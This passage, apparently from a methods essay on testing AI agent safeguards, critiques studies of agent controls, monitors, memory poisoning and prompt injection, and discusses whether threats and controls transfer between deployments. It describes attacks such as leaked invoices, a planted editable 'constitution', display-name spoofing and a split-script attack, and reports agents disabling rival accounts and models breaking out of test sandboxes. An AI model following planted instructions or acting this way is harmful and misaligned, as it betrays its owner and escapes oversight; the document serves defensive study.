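Success rose by 6.2 percentage points and token use fell by 44%. The rise in success rests on few failures, 12 before and 14 after. Governor adjusts its rules only when a chi-square test with Yates's correction for small samples gives a value of at least 3.84. The same test gives about 3.1 for the rise in success, which would not meet the standard Deng set for individual rules. Without the correction, the value is 3.96, which just passes. Chance is therefore a serious rival explanation for the rise.

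Deng acknowledges that the study did not randomly assign tasks to the two periods, and that the mix of tasks, the user's behaviour and unrelated improvements to the system may all have contributed. Deng did keep the system prompt, tool definitions and skill templates unchanged for all eight days, so changes to them cannot explain the improvement.

The dates suggest that the workload changed. The first period ran from Friday to Monday and the second from Tuesday to Friday, so only the first included a weekend. The agent handled about 25 tasks a day in the first period and 62 in the second, and the added tasks may well have been of a different kind. Shorter tasks use fewer tokens, so a shift toward them could explain part of the token saving. It probably doesn't explain all of the saving, because the 193 traces in which a rule fired still used 35% fewer tokens than the earlier average, though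 those tasks may have been easier too.

The model may also have changed. According to Deng, every trace used Qwen-3.6-plus-preview, a model from Alibaba. OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 Plus Preview* (2026), a page on a marketplace for AI models, gives the release date as 30 March, the last day of the first period. Deng may have had earlier access through Alibaba. If not, the new model arrived at almost the same time as Governor.

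The paper's step counts are inconsistent. Deng gives a mean of 8.7 steps for all 347 traces, but the table's figures for the two periods imply a mean of 16.4. The paper also lists 146 tasks in which the rule against long exploration fired, but only 143 tasks with three explorations in a row. The rule required at least eight in a row in its first version and 12 later, so every task in which it fired should be among the 143. Deng must have counted steps in more than one way, and readers can't tell whether the method differed between the periods.

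The lower rows of the table compare tasks from the same four days. Tasks in which a rule fired succeeded more often than tasks in which none did, 96.4% against 86.8%. This does not show that the rules helped, because most rules can fire only if a task lasts long enough. A task that fails at its third step never reaches 12 explorations, so it is counted in the group without interventions. Deng notes that this group consists mainly of short tasks, whose failures came in the first few steps, before any rule could apply. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. For example, patients who receive a transplant must have survived the waiting list, so on average they will outlive those who never received one even if the operation is useless.

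Deng wrote one of Governor's rules to end tasks that ran too long, then disabled it because long tasks usually succeeded. The results still list 43 tasks under this rule, all successful. Either the rule was off during those tasks and can't have helped them, or it was on and had a perfect record even though Deng considered it a mistake. A high success rate among the tasks that trigger a rule is therefore no evidence that the rule helps.

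It would be fairer to apply the rules to the 101 earlier traces, find the tasks in which a rule would have fired, and compare their success rate with the 96.4%. Every task in the comparison would then have lasted long enough for a rule to fire, but the other differences between the two periods would remain.

Deng also looked at 2,000 public traces from another agent, SWE-agent, and found that two of the same patterns were associated with failure. This supports the link between those two patterns and failure, but the traces provide no evidence about Governor's effect because it did not run on those tasks.

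### Testing a control on the incidents behind it

Deng at least tested Governor on new tasks. Another common method is to test a new control on old incidents to see whether it would have stopped them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a test. During limited internal use of a model built to work unattended for long periods, the company observed unwanted actions that its earlier evaluations had not captured. It paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model further, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it.

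OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier episodes with the new safeguards. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. It doesn't say how many episodes it replayed or how many actions the old and new safeguards each caught, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

Even with full counts, such a test would overstate the value of the safeguards, because the engineers knew the incidents when they designed the safeguards and could fit them to the details. Suppose the owner of the office assistant responds to the forwarded invoices with a rule that blocks attachments to suppliers. If she replays the supplier's email, the rule stops the invoices and scores one out of one. But the replay doesn't test a request for the same figures in the text of a reply, which her rule doesn't cover.

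Chance can add to the overstatement. OpenAI notes that a replay may not reproduce the misaligned action, because the model behaves randomly and the company could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. If an agent takes a harmful action in 30% of runs from the same starting point, and engineers replay only the runs in which it did so, about 70% of the replays will not contain the action even without a new control, which is regression to the mean again. Measuring the share of harmful actions that a safeguard catches, instead of the share of runs without one, reduces the problem, but a fair comparison still requires many replays with both the old and new safeguards.

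OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored limited access. This compares the periods before and after OpenAI made all the changes together. Replaying the incidents is still worthwhile, because a safeguard that can't stop the incidents that prompted it is clearly inadequate.

### Switching a control off and on again

The owner can learn more from a single-case experiment called a withdrawal design, in which she switches the approval step off and on in alternate fortnights. If, over four fortnights, errors fall each time she adds the step and rise when she removes it, any other cause would have to follow the same schedule. A new model might arrive in the week she first adds the step, but it is unlikely to disappear when she removes the step and return two weeks later.

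The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, requires at least three demonstrations of an effect in a single-case experiment. With fewer, it rates the study as providing no evidence of a causal relationship. A single before-and-after comparison can provide only one demonstration. The owner's four periods can provide three, one at each change from one period to the next.

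She should set the dates beforehand, since she would otherwise be tempted to bring the control back after a bad day. The design also requires the control's effect to end when she removes it. If she has read every draft carefully for two weeks, she may keep the habit after the button is gone. An agent with persistent memory may also keep notes from the period with the control. Either would make a useful control look weaker than it is.

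Withdrawing a control does not help when failures are rare. If the assistant handles 20 emails a day and would misdirect one in a thousand without the approval step, the expected number of misdirected emails in two weeks is 0.28. There is a 76% chance that she would see none and conclude that she never needed the approval step.

Ablation, switching off one component to see what changes, is often quicker because researchers can run both versions on a fixed set of tasks. It can also keep them from crediting their own work too soon. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested four models with and without its memory-control software, before the software had learned anything. One model's success rate rose from 45.4% to 50.6%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 11.6. The intervals for the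 other three models also included zero, so the researchers concluded that the software contributed nothing measurable by itself.

When an ablation finds no failures with a control switched on, it is important to check that a failure could have occurred. *MutMem* (2026), on a safeguard for an agent's stored memories, includes such a check. The researchers added false passages to the memory for 100 questions. In all 100 cases, at least one false passage reached the pool of candidates from which the system chooses five. With the safeguard bypassed, the system chose false passages in 94 cases. In the three other versions tested, it never chose any. These zeros can't be due to the attack failing to reach the safeguard, because it did so every time. The safeguard may have slightly reduced accuracy, since without an attack the system answered 71 of 100 questions correctly when the safeguard was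 bypassed and 68 or 69 when it was on.

Ablation can mislead when controls overlap. Suppose an office has both an approval step and a rule against sending attachments to strangers. Removing either one may change nothing, because the other still stops the invoices, so the owner might wrongly conclude that she needs neither. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) tests a system of memory checkpoints by removing one at a time, and notes that each comparison measures what a checkpoint contributes when the others are in place. Removing the most important one lowered the main defence score from 73.6% to 60.0%, but installing that checkpoint alone might not raise the score by 13.6 points.

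### A planned test of reminders

Helwig has registered two ablations of his memory software and set the rules for interpreting the results before collecting any data. In the first, the software will insert no reminders for 14 days. It will still record each time it would have inserted one, so he will have a denominator.

Helwig wants to know whether the reminders prevent repeated work. An incident counts if he asks the agent to build something, the software would have warned that it already exists, and the agent then starts on an overlapping version. He and the agent will each judge the overlap without seeing the other's answers, and Helwig will report any disagreements. He will divide the number of incidents by the number of prompts that show an intention to build, investigate or decide something, and compare that rate with the rate for the preceding 14 days.

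| Result of the 14 days without reminders | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| At least two incidents, and fewer in the preceding 14 days at a comparable volume of work | Supported |
| No incidents, although the software would have given at least five warnings | Refuted |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

In the second ablation, he will switch off the health check at the start of each session for 14 days. He will measure the delay between the first sign in the logs of a naturally occurring fault and the first attempt to repair it. He will count the benefit of the health check as supported if at least two faults occur and the median delay is at least four times as long as with the check. If fewer than two faults occur, the result is inconclusive. He doesn't say in the paper what result would refute the benefit.

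This is much better than claiming success from a falling count, but the first test may be inconclusive. In the ten days of August that Helwig recorded in detail, only one reminder reached a prompt where somebody could use it. At that rate, 14 days would produce one or two suppressed warnings, short of the five needed for a refutation. August had about a sixth of the usual load, so 14 days at the usual load might produce eight.

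Reminders that have no effect could also pass the test by luck. Suppose repeated work occurs at random, once a fortnight on average, whether or not the reminders are on. The chance that the period without reminders has at least two incidents, and more than the period before it, is about 21%. The plan compares only two periods, so a change of model or workload between them could produce the same result. Switching the reminders back on and repeating the cycle would help with both problems. Both judges also know whether the reminders are on, although they can't see each other's answers.

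Helwig registered the plan on 30 August 2026 and promised to publish the results whatever they are. He does not appear to have published any yet.

### Planting the same fault in identical cases

In paired failure injection, an investigator plants a known fault in a task and runs identical copies of the task under different controls. Because only the control differs, a change of workload, model or operator can't explain a difference in their results.

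Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, used this design to compare ways of deciding whether a coding agent may write to a file. He built 174 cases. Half had a planted fault, such as a write outside the permitted folders, a hidden password or a disabled test, and the other half were harmless counterparts. The strict rule refuses a write if any check fails. The score rule adds up weighted warning signals and refuses the write if the total reaches a threshold. The simplest rule looks only at the declared file path and the format of the change. After the first run, he extended the checks to cover seven faults they had missed and ran the cases again.

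| Rule | Faulty writes admitted, first run (of 87) | Faulty writes admitted, second run (of 87) | Harmless writes refused, second run (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Score, with a vendor's example settings | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Score, with the best settings found | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Declared path and format only | 62 | 62 | 0 |

Zabolotnii first tried the score rule only with the vendor's settings, which made scoring look much worse than strict checks. The vendor's weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the threshold was 0.6, so no single warning could stop a write. When the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any warning stops a write, and the two rules make the same decision in every case. He discovered that the settings caused the difference only because he tried many of them on the same cases.

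The study also gives an idea of how much a test on known incidents can overstate a control. The zeros in the second run come from the same cases that had exposed the gaps in the checks. Zabolotnii then had a model from another vendor write 124 new cases, 79 of them with faults. He gave it the policy and a public description of the checks, but not the checks themselves or the earlier cases. The strict rule admitted 35 of the 79 faulty cases, or 44%. He found that 17 of these were outside what the checks are supposed to catch and two more came from errors in the test setup. That leaves 16 out of 62, or 26%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 38%. The score rule with its best settings admitted the same cases, since neither rule can act on a fault that no check detects.

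Pseudoreplication can also occur in constructed cases. An earlier edition of the paper reported 280 cases, but an internal review found that most were near-copies. Zabolotnii then rebuilt the set so that each case was a distinct mechanism.

Even a well-built set can't show how often a real agent would produce these faults, how much harm they would do, or how much trouble the refusals would cause people waiting for the work. Zabolotnii acknowledges this and describes a study that is still needed. Researchers would plant faults in paired copies of realistic task records, get labels from two qualified reviewers, and measure harmful releases, false refusals and delays.

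### When removing a control is dangerous

Many operators will object that switching off a safeguard just to see what happens is reckless, and for some controls they are right. Nobody should remove the approval step from an agent that pays invoices in order to count the wrong payments. The objection is weaker for Helwig's first test, which would probably result in some repeated work.

One alternative is to run a control silently for a few weeks, so that it logs every action it would have blocked but lets the action through. This is safest before the control first goes into use, when it adds no danger because the actions would have gone through anyway. If Deng had run Governor silently in the first four days, the paper could have compared tasks that met the same conditions with and without the messages. If a control is already in use, the owner can leave it on and log what it blocks.

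Such a log counts interventions, not prevented harm. Some of the blocked emails would have been harmless, and the owner might have caught others herself. The log also leaves out every harmful action the control failed to recognize. A control that never blocked anything can't show how the agent would respond to a block. The agent might stop, ask the owner, or look for another way to do the same thing.

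The other alternative is for the owner to set up a copy of the assistant with invented emails, a fictional address book and a mail server that delivers nothing. She can then remove the approval step from the copy and attack it as often as she likes. She has to make sure the copy is isolated, since Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access.

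A synthetic test measures how a control responds to the attacks its designer thought of, but not how often those attacks occur in the deployment. It also leaves out human behavior, since a simulated owner who approves or rejects drafts by a fixed rule can't show whether the real owner reads them when busy. The invented material may also differ from real material in ways that affect the result. Of the 35 faulty writes that passed Zabolotnii's strict rule, 11 contained placeholder passwords and keys, which his scanner deliberately ignores because they don't give access to anything. The test may therefore have made the scanner look worse than it would with real secrets.

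## Why threat categories carry over more readily than controls

Suppose the owner of the office assistant has tested her approval step by switching it off and on, and has good evidence that it works in her office. A friend who runs a warehouse agent reads her report. The forwarded invoices should worry him, because his agent also reads messages from outsiders and can act on them. But the approval step may be useless to him, because his agent places hundreds of orders overnight, when nobody is awake to approve them.

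He can therefore borrow the threat with more confidence than the control. The general argument has six steps:

1. Many threats arise from features that most agents share, such as tools, stored memory, and a single context that holds both instructions and data.
2. The new system has these features.
3. The new system is therefore probably exposed to the same threats.
4. A control works only under certain conditions, known as support factors.
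5. The new system may lack some of these conditions.
6. The control may therefore fail in the new system, even though it worked in the first one.

### Features that agents share

A language model receives its owner's instructions and the supplier's email as one sequence of text. The surrounding software can label the two parts, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and the model may not follow them. Any agent that reads outside material therefore runs some risk of treating it as an order.

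*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, counts this mixing among six features of agent design that explain why the same threats recur across tasks and implementations. The second is stored memory, since an attacker who plants a false note once may influence the agent weeks later, when it retrieves the note as its own record. The third is tool use, which lets an agent act with its owner's permissions, so a stranger who misleads the agent can in effect use those permissions. Security researchers have called this the confused deputy problem since 1988. Fourth, agents act on observations they can't verify, so a false price list can mislead them even if it contains no instructions. Fifth, small errors early in a long task can grow as later steps build on them. The sixth feature is the interaction of several agents.

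Xu and colleagues sort 17 families of threats under these six headings and call the framework "time-invariant". Their evidence can't support that term, because they assigned the threats by judgement and headings this broad would fit most failures anyone could report.

Audits of real products provide better evidence. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026), a review of 50 papers, reports that audits between April and September 2025 found exploitable weaknesses in eight coding agents from different developers. Two of the reports it cites, both by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describe data theft. The data left Claude Code through DNS requests, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and left Cursor through Mermaid, a language for drawing diagrams. A developer at Cursor who read about Claude Code would have been right to look for a similar leak, but blocking DNS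 requests would not have stopped Cursor's leak.

An operator still has to check which features her own agent has. Chen and colleagues define an open agentic system by five properties: a language model that plans, tools that change things, memory that lasts between sessions, permission to run commands on a computer or server, and extensions written by third parties. They list 16 such products, including the coding agent Aider. According to their table, Aider has neither memory nor third-party extensions, so it doesn't meet the definition, and warnings about poisoned memory would not apply to it.

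### What a control needs

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), a book on why policies that succeed in one place fail in another, Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie use the term "support factors" for the conditions a policy needs in order to work. One of their examples is a nutrition project in Bangladesh, modelled on a successful one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Both projects taught mothers how to feed their children better. The teaching was sound, but it relied on mothers controlling the food. In rural Bangladesh, many mothers could not act on what they had learned because men often did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided how to divide the food.

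Cartwright and Hardie conclude that evidence of a policy's success in one place shows only that it worked there. To expect the same result elsewhere, one also has to show that the policy can have the same influence in the new place and that its support factors are present.

The office's approval step can stop a harmful action only if the action passes through a draft and the owner reads it, so there must be few enough drafts that she keeps reading them. The right person must also be the one approving, and when Ash wiped its own email setup, the wrong person approved.

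I think the argument about controls partly applies to threats too, because threats also have support factors. The invoices left the office only because the assistant read outside mail and could attach files.

 

Threat categories carry over more readily than controls because a threat's conditions are mostly technical facts, which another operator can look up in their own agent's settings. Whether an approval step works also depends on habits, workload and how persistent attackers are, and the settings don't show these. A control also has to cover most of the routes an attacker would try, while a threat needs only one open route.

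Wrongly assuming that a control carries over is also more dangerous than wrongly assuming that a threat does. If the friend checks for a threat his agent doesn't face, he loses an afternoon, but if he relies on a control that doesn't work in his deployment, he may give the agent more freedom because he believes it is safe. This doesn't make the threat any more likely to be real, but it justifies requiring less evidence to investigate a threat than to rely on a control.

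### Fundamental and contingent failures

Shapira and colleagues divide their agents' failures into contingent ones, which better engineering would probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different design. The bugs in OpenClaw's scheduled jobs seem contingent, since its developers fixed some of them during the study. Shapira and colleagues classify prompt injection as fundamental because the model receives instructions and data in the same form.

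For example, someone other than an agent's owner persuaded the agent to adopt a "constitution" and link to it from its memory. The document was on GitHub, where the attacker could still edit it, and later versions included "holidays" on which the agent was supposed to do things such as shut down other agents. In another attack, someone changed their display name to match the owner's and gave orders in a new channel, where the agent accepted them.

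The second attack shows why the boundary is "not always clean", as Shapira and colleagues admit. A developer can use ordinary engineering to make the software check account numbers instead of display names. But the model would still receive the result of that check alongside the sender's message, and might rely on the message instead.

Their claim that models cannot distinguish instructions from data is too strong if it means that the source of a message makes no difference. Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) used *ASEval*, a system for testing agent security, to run attacks on OpenClaw with eleven models. Attacks in a single user message succeeded in 40.9% of cases, against 13.6% for attacks hidden in tool output. The researchers suggest that models give more weight to their users, and that OpenClaw adds its own protective instructions to tool output. Together, the models and OpenClaw clearly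 treat the two sources differently, but not reliably enough to stop the attacks.

The classification also comes from reasoning about how agents work, not from testing which repairs fail. It is most useful for judging how long a warning will stay relevant, since a fundamental failure will probably survive the next upgrade and a contingent one may not. It is less useful for judging how many systems a failure affects today, because thousands of installations can share one poorly chosen default setting.

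### Predicting a control's success elsewhere

Sometimes an operator can calculate how well a control will work in her own system. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, studied when researchers can transfer a causal effect from an experiment to a new population in which they can only observe. In a simple case, the two populations differ only in their mix of some characteristic z, and the effect in the new one is:

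P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

For an agent, x can be a control and y the event that the control stops a harmful request. do(x) means that somebody put the control in place rather than found it already in use. P refers to the first system and P* to the new one. For each value of z, the operator multiplies the control's success rate in the first system by how common that value is in the new system, then adds up the results.

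Suppose the control is a message that asks whoever made a request to confirm it, and z is the source of the request. The owner sometimes asks for something harmful by mistake, such as sending the payroll to the whole company. She notices when the agent asks her to confirm, so the control stops 95% of her harmful requests. Strangers usually confirm, but some give up, so it stops 40% of theirs. In the first office, 95% of harmful requests come from the owner and 5% from others. The control's overall success rate is:

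0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.92

A second office receives half of its harmful requests from outsiders. There the success rate is:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.68

The control is the same, but the share of harmful requests that get through has risen from about 8% to about 32%. A report that gave only the 92% figure would have misled the second office. If it had given the two rates separately, the second office could have done this calculation before installing anything.

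If the first office had never received a harmful request from an outsider, the 40% would be unknown and the second office couldn't use the formula. The second office's success rate could be anywhere from 47.5%, if the control stops no outsiders, to 97.5%, if it stops them all. A few requests from outsiders would narrow that range only slightly. If the first office logged 100 harmful requests, only five came from outsiders, and the control stopped two of those five, the 95% confidence interval for the 40% would run from 5% to 85%. Even if the owner's 95% were exact, the prediction for the second office could be anything from 50% to 90%.

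*SCM and meta analysis* (2021), a university note on the method, states that the formula holds only if (Y ⊥ S | X, Z), where S stands for the differences between the two systems. The researcher checks this condition on a causal diagram after removing the arrows that lead into X. In the example, the condition means that once we know the control is in place and who made the request, knowing which office received the request doesn't help us predict whether the control will stop it. The condition fails if the first office's outsiders are confused customers and the second's are professional criminals, who will confirm every time.

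Borrowing from a single deployment is difficult because each support factor is a possible z. The first office has one model, one owner and one set of habits. If its owner reads every message carefully, its log can't show how the control performs with a careless owner. Likewise, if no outsiders had written, the log couldn't show how the control handles them. Three support factors with two values each make eight combinations, and one office may have had only one or two of them.

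A control can also change the mix of attacks. For example, attackers who find that the agent questions their emails may switch to leaving instructions in shared documents. *The Do-Calculus Revisited (2012)* includes a case in which the populations differ in how z (here, the type of attack) depends on x (the control). The second office would then need to know its mix of attacks after the control is in place, which it can't observe before installing the control.

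### A healthcare fleet with borrowed threats

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. They use Claude and run on OpenClaw, the framework that Shapira and colleagues used. Maiti drew up six threat areas by comparing such agents' capabilities with the eleven published cases and with HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

The paper cites those cases as evidence for four of the areas: misuse of commands, sending data out over the network, planted instructions, and disclosure from databases. The other two, exposed passwords and inconsistent settings across machines, came from an audit of the fleet itself. The four borrowed areas plausibly apply to the fleet because it uses the same framework, but the shared framework also makes the fleet an easy test of whether threats carry over. The database area also requires extrapolating from email to patient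 records. One agent in the original study gave 124 email records to someone who was not its owner, and Maiti argues that an agent with access to a clinical database could do the same with patient records. The paper reports no such disclosure in the fleet.

Maiti then designed four layers of controls. The abstract describes the architecture as "developed and deployed", but a later section calls most of it the "current migration target".

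| Layer | Intended function | State in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation with gVisor | Stands between the agent and the operating system, so that a hijacked agent can't reach the host or other agents' files | Planned |
| Credential proxy | Holds passwords and keys in a separate program, so that the agent never sees them | Planned; keys remained in files |
| Network allowlist | Blocks connections to any address that is not on the agent's list | Planned; the newest machine image filtered DNS lookups and logged outgoing traffic |
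| Prompt integrity | Tells the model who sent each message and which content to distrust | Five written rules in use on all nine agents; the full version belonged to the planned system |

The fleet therefore relied on part of the layer that Maiti calls the most brittle, because that layer works only if the model follows its instructions. The published allowlists also look more like a design than a running configuration. They permit connections to Anthropic's servers but not to Amazon's Bedrock service, through which the fleet reaches Claude, so agents that followed them as written could not reach the model.

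Maiti uses a table to assign each of the eleven cases to the layer that should address it, but doesn't report rerunning any of them against these controls. Maiti counts nine cases as directly mitigated, one as partly mitigated and one as out of scope. The nine must include a case in which two agents helped each other with a download problem, which is marked in the table as needing no defence. Excluding it leaves eight directly mitigated cases, although Maiti claims in the abstract that the controls cover all eleven.

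Some of the eight are doubtful too. The table assigns Ash's email reset to the isolation layer, which is supposed to limit the damage. But Ash already ran on its own virtual machine, and the damage was to the email setup inside that machine, so isolation would have protected the other agents but not Ash's owner. The allowlist for research agents includes GitHub, so an attacker could ask one of them to post confidential data there. Rerunning the cases would have exposed problems like these.

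The stated length of the deployment is also hard to reconcile with its dates. Maiti reports 90 days of progressive hardening across three versions of the machine image, dated 3 February, 16 February and 9 March 2026. These dates span 34 days, and even the end of March was only 56 days after the first version. The 90 days may include earlier work, but Maiti doesn't explain this. The borrowed threats probably had little influence on the first two versions, since Shapira and colleagues released their paper on 23 February.

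The version comparison lists which controls each version had, not how many attacks or failures occurred, so it can't show that the fleet became safer. The audit of 11 March is better evidence, but it shows problems rather than success. It found 12 keys in one agent's startup file and, on two machines, configuration files that any user could read. Maiti reports that the audit agent fixed the serious findings that day by removing the keys and restricting access to the files. Unless the keys were also replaced, which the paper doesn't mention, anyone who had already copied them could still use them.

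The paper lists Maiti as vice-president of trust at Commure and founder and chief executive of nFactor Technologies, so Maiti has reason to present the design as successful. It also announces an open-source release that includes a synthetic fleet for testing the controls, which would let other people run the missing tests.

Even if the allowlist works perfectly in this fleet, the office assistant may not be able to use it. A research agent that needs three fixed addresses loses little when the network blocks the rest. The assistant has to write to new people every week, so its owner must allow outgoing email, and the invoices can leak that way. Maiti proposes blocking all outgoing email in response to a case where an agent sent libellous messages to its contacts. That control depends on a support factor missing from the office, an agent that doesn't need email.

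### What a borrowed list of threats can miss

A threat category can carry over because it is too vague to be wrong, but a good one is specific enough that an operator could find that it doesn't apply to her. Chen and colleagues include "governance failure" among their nine types of failure, covering weak revocation of permissions, unnoticed changes of policy and missing incident response. Almost any organisation fits that description but would not know from it what to test. Ma and colleagues more usefully divide malicious add-ons into two threats. An attacker may trick the agent into installing one, or get it to run one that is already there. An operator whose agent can't install add-ons can rule out the first threat and check her existing add-ons for the second.

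A borrowed list also leaves out whatever the first system never faced. The agents in the red-team study had no clinical database, and Maiti needed an audit of the fleet to find the exposed keys. Combining many studies helps only if they cover different problems. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 33 are attacks, defences or benchmarks, only three are audits, and two concern operations. A list based on this literature will probably include few of the problems that appear after months of ordinary use, such as permissions that nobody withdrew.

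Severity rankings carry over less well than the categories themselves. Ma and colleagues built 1,512 attack cases and ran each one three times with every model. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and its verdict matched a human's in 193 of 200 sampled runs. In the harder half of the cases, which the researchers designed specifically for agents, the share that succeeded in at least one run ranged from 15% with GPT-5.4 to 78% with Qwen3.5-35B.

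The differences within categories were even larger. Attacks that aimed to send data to an outsider never succeeded with GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but every such attack succeeded at least once with Qwen3.5-35B. An operator who used Qwen and copied a threat ranking from a GPT-5.4 system might put data theft last, when it should be near the top. But a third of the attacks with malicious add-ons succeeded against GPT-5.4.

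These results support both halves of the argument. All eleven systems had the same framework and faced the same attacks, and every one failed some of the tests, so the threats were present in all of them. The systems used different models, whose training to refuse harmful actions is itself a control, and the protection this training gave varied enormously.

Severity also depends on what the agent can damage. Maiti rates disclosure from databases as critical, which makes sense for patient records but is irrelevant to an assistant without a database. The same paper rates planted instructions one level lower and doesn't explain how it arrived at the ratings. The office owner might reasonably rank planted instructions higher, because they are the most likely way to lose the invoices.

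### Principles and settings

Some controls do carry over, at least as principles. One is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its task. Xu and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper and connect it to agents whose broad or long-lasting permissions make every mistake more harmful. The rule applies to the office, the warehouse and the hospital because it works regardless of why an agent misbehaves. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whether a criminal or a misunderstanding prompted the attempt.

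The settings carry over less readily. Chen and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads a GitHub issue containing hidden instructions, sends the developer's cloud password to an attacker and deletes the project's history. They recommend limiting the agent to the project folder and denying it access to password files. For the office assistant, the same principle might mean allowing access to this year's correspondence but not to last year's invoices. Copying the folder restriction would not protect those invoices if they were in the permitted folder.

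Controls outside the model also tend to need fewer support factors than controls that rely on its judgement. A file permission works the same way whichever model runs the agent, but a written rule such as "tool output is untrusted" depends on the model to follow it, so a change of model can weaken the rule. The operator still has to ask whether the control blocks the harm she cares about. For example, isolating Ash would not save the email setup, even if the isolation worked as designed.

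How well a control works can depend heavily on the system around it. Ma and colleagues added Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model that reads an agent's interactions and flags unsafe ones, to two of their OpenClaw systems. On the same set of standard attacks, it detected 5.3% of harmful runs when the agent used Qwen3.5-35B and 17.8% when it used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Part of the difference may be because different attacks succeeded against the two models, but an operator who borrows the guardrail would still not know how well it would work in their own system.

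### Whether tests carry over

Ma and colleagues make a stronger claim about their own work. They acknowledge that they tested only OpenClaw, but argue that their test cases and attack methods "transfer to other systems" because current agents share a common architecture. This applies the first half of the six-step argument to tests. They varied the model eleven times but never the framework, so their results can't confirm the claim.

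The claim is most convincing for the methods of attack. In one, the attacker splits a harmful script into innocent-looking pieces, has the agent save one each turn, and then asks it to run the whole file. Any agent that can write and run files over several turns could face this attack. Individual test cases are more closely tied to OpenClaw. Some tamper with its memory file, and these would need rewriting for an agent that stores its memory differently and would be meaningless for Aider. The add-on cases started from popular add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace.

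The scores are the least likely to carry over. Attacks through tool output had the lowest success rate, and the researchers suggest that OpenClaw's protective instructions may be part of the reason. On a framework without those instructions, such attacks might succeed much more often, so an operator who relied on the OpenClaw scores could leave the most exposed route unguarded.

Chen and colleagues are more cautious. They write that browser agents, mobile agents, and robots have different constraints and trust assumptions, so some of their conclusions may need adapting. They add that benchmark success rates don't map directly to deployment risk. They haven't tested these reservations either, but reservations require less evidence than a claim that tests transfer.

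The two positions are compatible if one separates a test from its result. The warehouse owner can adapt the split script to his own agent and run it without assuming that it will succeed as often as it did on OpenClaw. Ma and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could also adapt the same cases to a second framework and measure how much the results differ.

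## What changes when one agent becomes several

Suppose the owner of the office assistant divides its work between a mail agent, which reads the inbox and sends replies, and a filing agent, which keeps her contracts and invoices in order. She is still the only principal, but each agent can now affect what the other reads or does. She spent four months learning how one agent worked alone, so she has to work out how much of what she learned still holds in a multi-agent system.

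### Failures that persist and failures that appear

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) deal with offices like hers, where one organisation sets up and controls every agent. They write that the risks of a single agent "carry forward" to any system with several. The mail agent can still mistake a supplier's request for an order, and the filing agent can still misread a date, so a report of either failure in a single-agent system remains useful to her.

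They also describe six ways several agents can fail together. Agents may pass errors along a chain, misunderstand each other's messages, share the blind spots of a common model, talk one another into a mistake, act on wrong assumptions about what the others know, or pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense.

One example of a spreading error involves a manufacturer with four agents. A forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a bar chart as 105 thousand. A purchasing agent then orders materials for the larger number, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. A person might have questioned the tenfold jump, but each agent treats the previous one's output as correct. Because the example is invented, it explains how an error could spread but isn't evidence of how often this happens.

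If five steps each succeed 98% of the time and nobody checks the results, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), whether one agent does all the steps or five agents do one each. Dividing the work makes failure more likely only if information gets lost between the agents. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, an engineering agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. A communications agent takes this to mean "repaired" and tells the public to use power as normal, and the surge in demand overloads the substation. A single agent with the engineering data might not have made that mistake.

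*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes several kinds of failure. An inherited failure is just as likely without the other agents. An amplified failure can happen with a single agent, but other agents make it more likely, more harmful or longer lasting. A composition-induced failure appears only when agents or steps combine. Some failures, such as collusion, require more than one agent.

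Researchers have to run the same attack against one agent and against several to tell an inherited failure from an amplified one. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations relevant to such failures, but only six included that comparison. The other 15 show that attacks succeed in multi-agent systems, but the same attacks might have succeeded just as often against one agent.

Agents with the same owner won't necessarily cooperate. *When AI Agents Clash*, a news report on an Anthropic study, describes how researchers gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions for one software project without telling them about each other. The agents took one another's changes for deliberate obstruction and escalated, for example by disabling rival accounts. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the agents were told to convert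 the same code to different programming languages. Two people in an office could create the same conflict by accident if they each wrote instructions for an agent and never compared them.

### What a single-agent analysis leaves out

Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could fail or come under attack. *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*, a guide to one method of doing this, lists the threats that an operator with only one agent can skip. They include false or altered messages between agents, collusion, conflicting decisions based on outdated shared records, and the takeover of an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others). If the owner borrowed a friend's single-agent analysis, she would have to add these threats herself, because even a careful one could properly leave them out.

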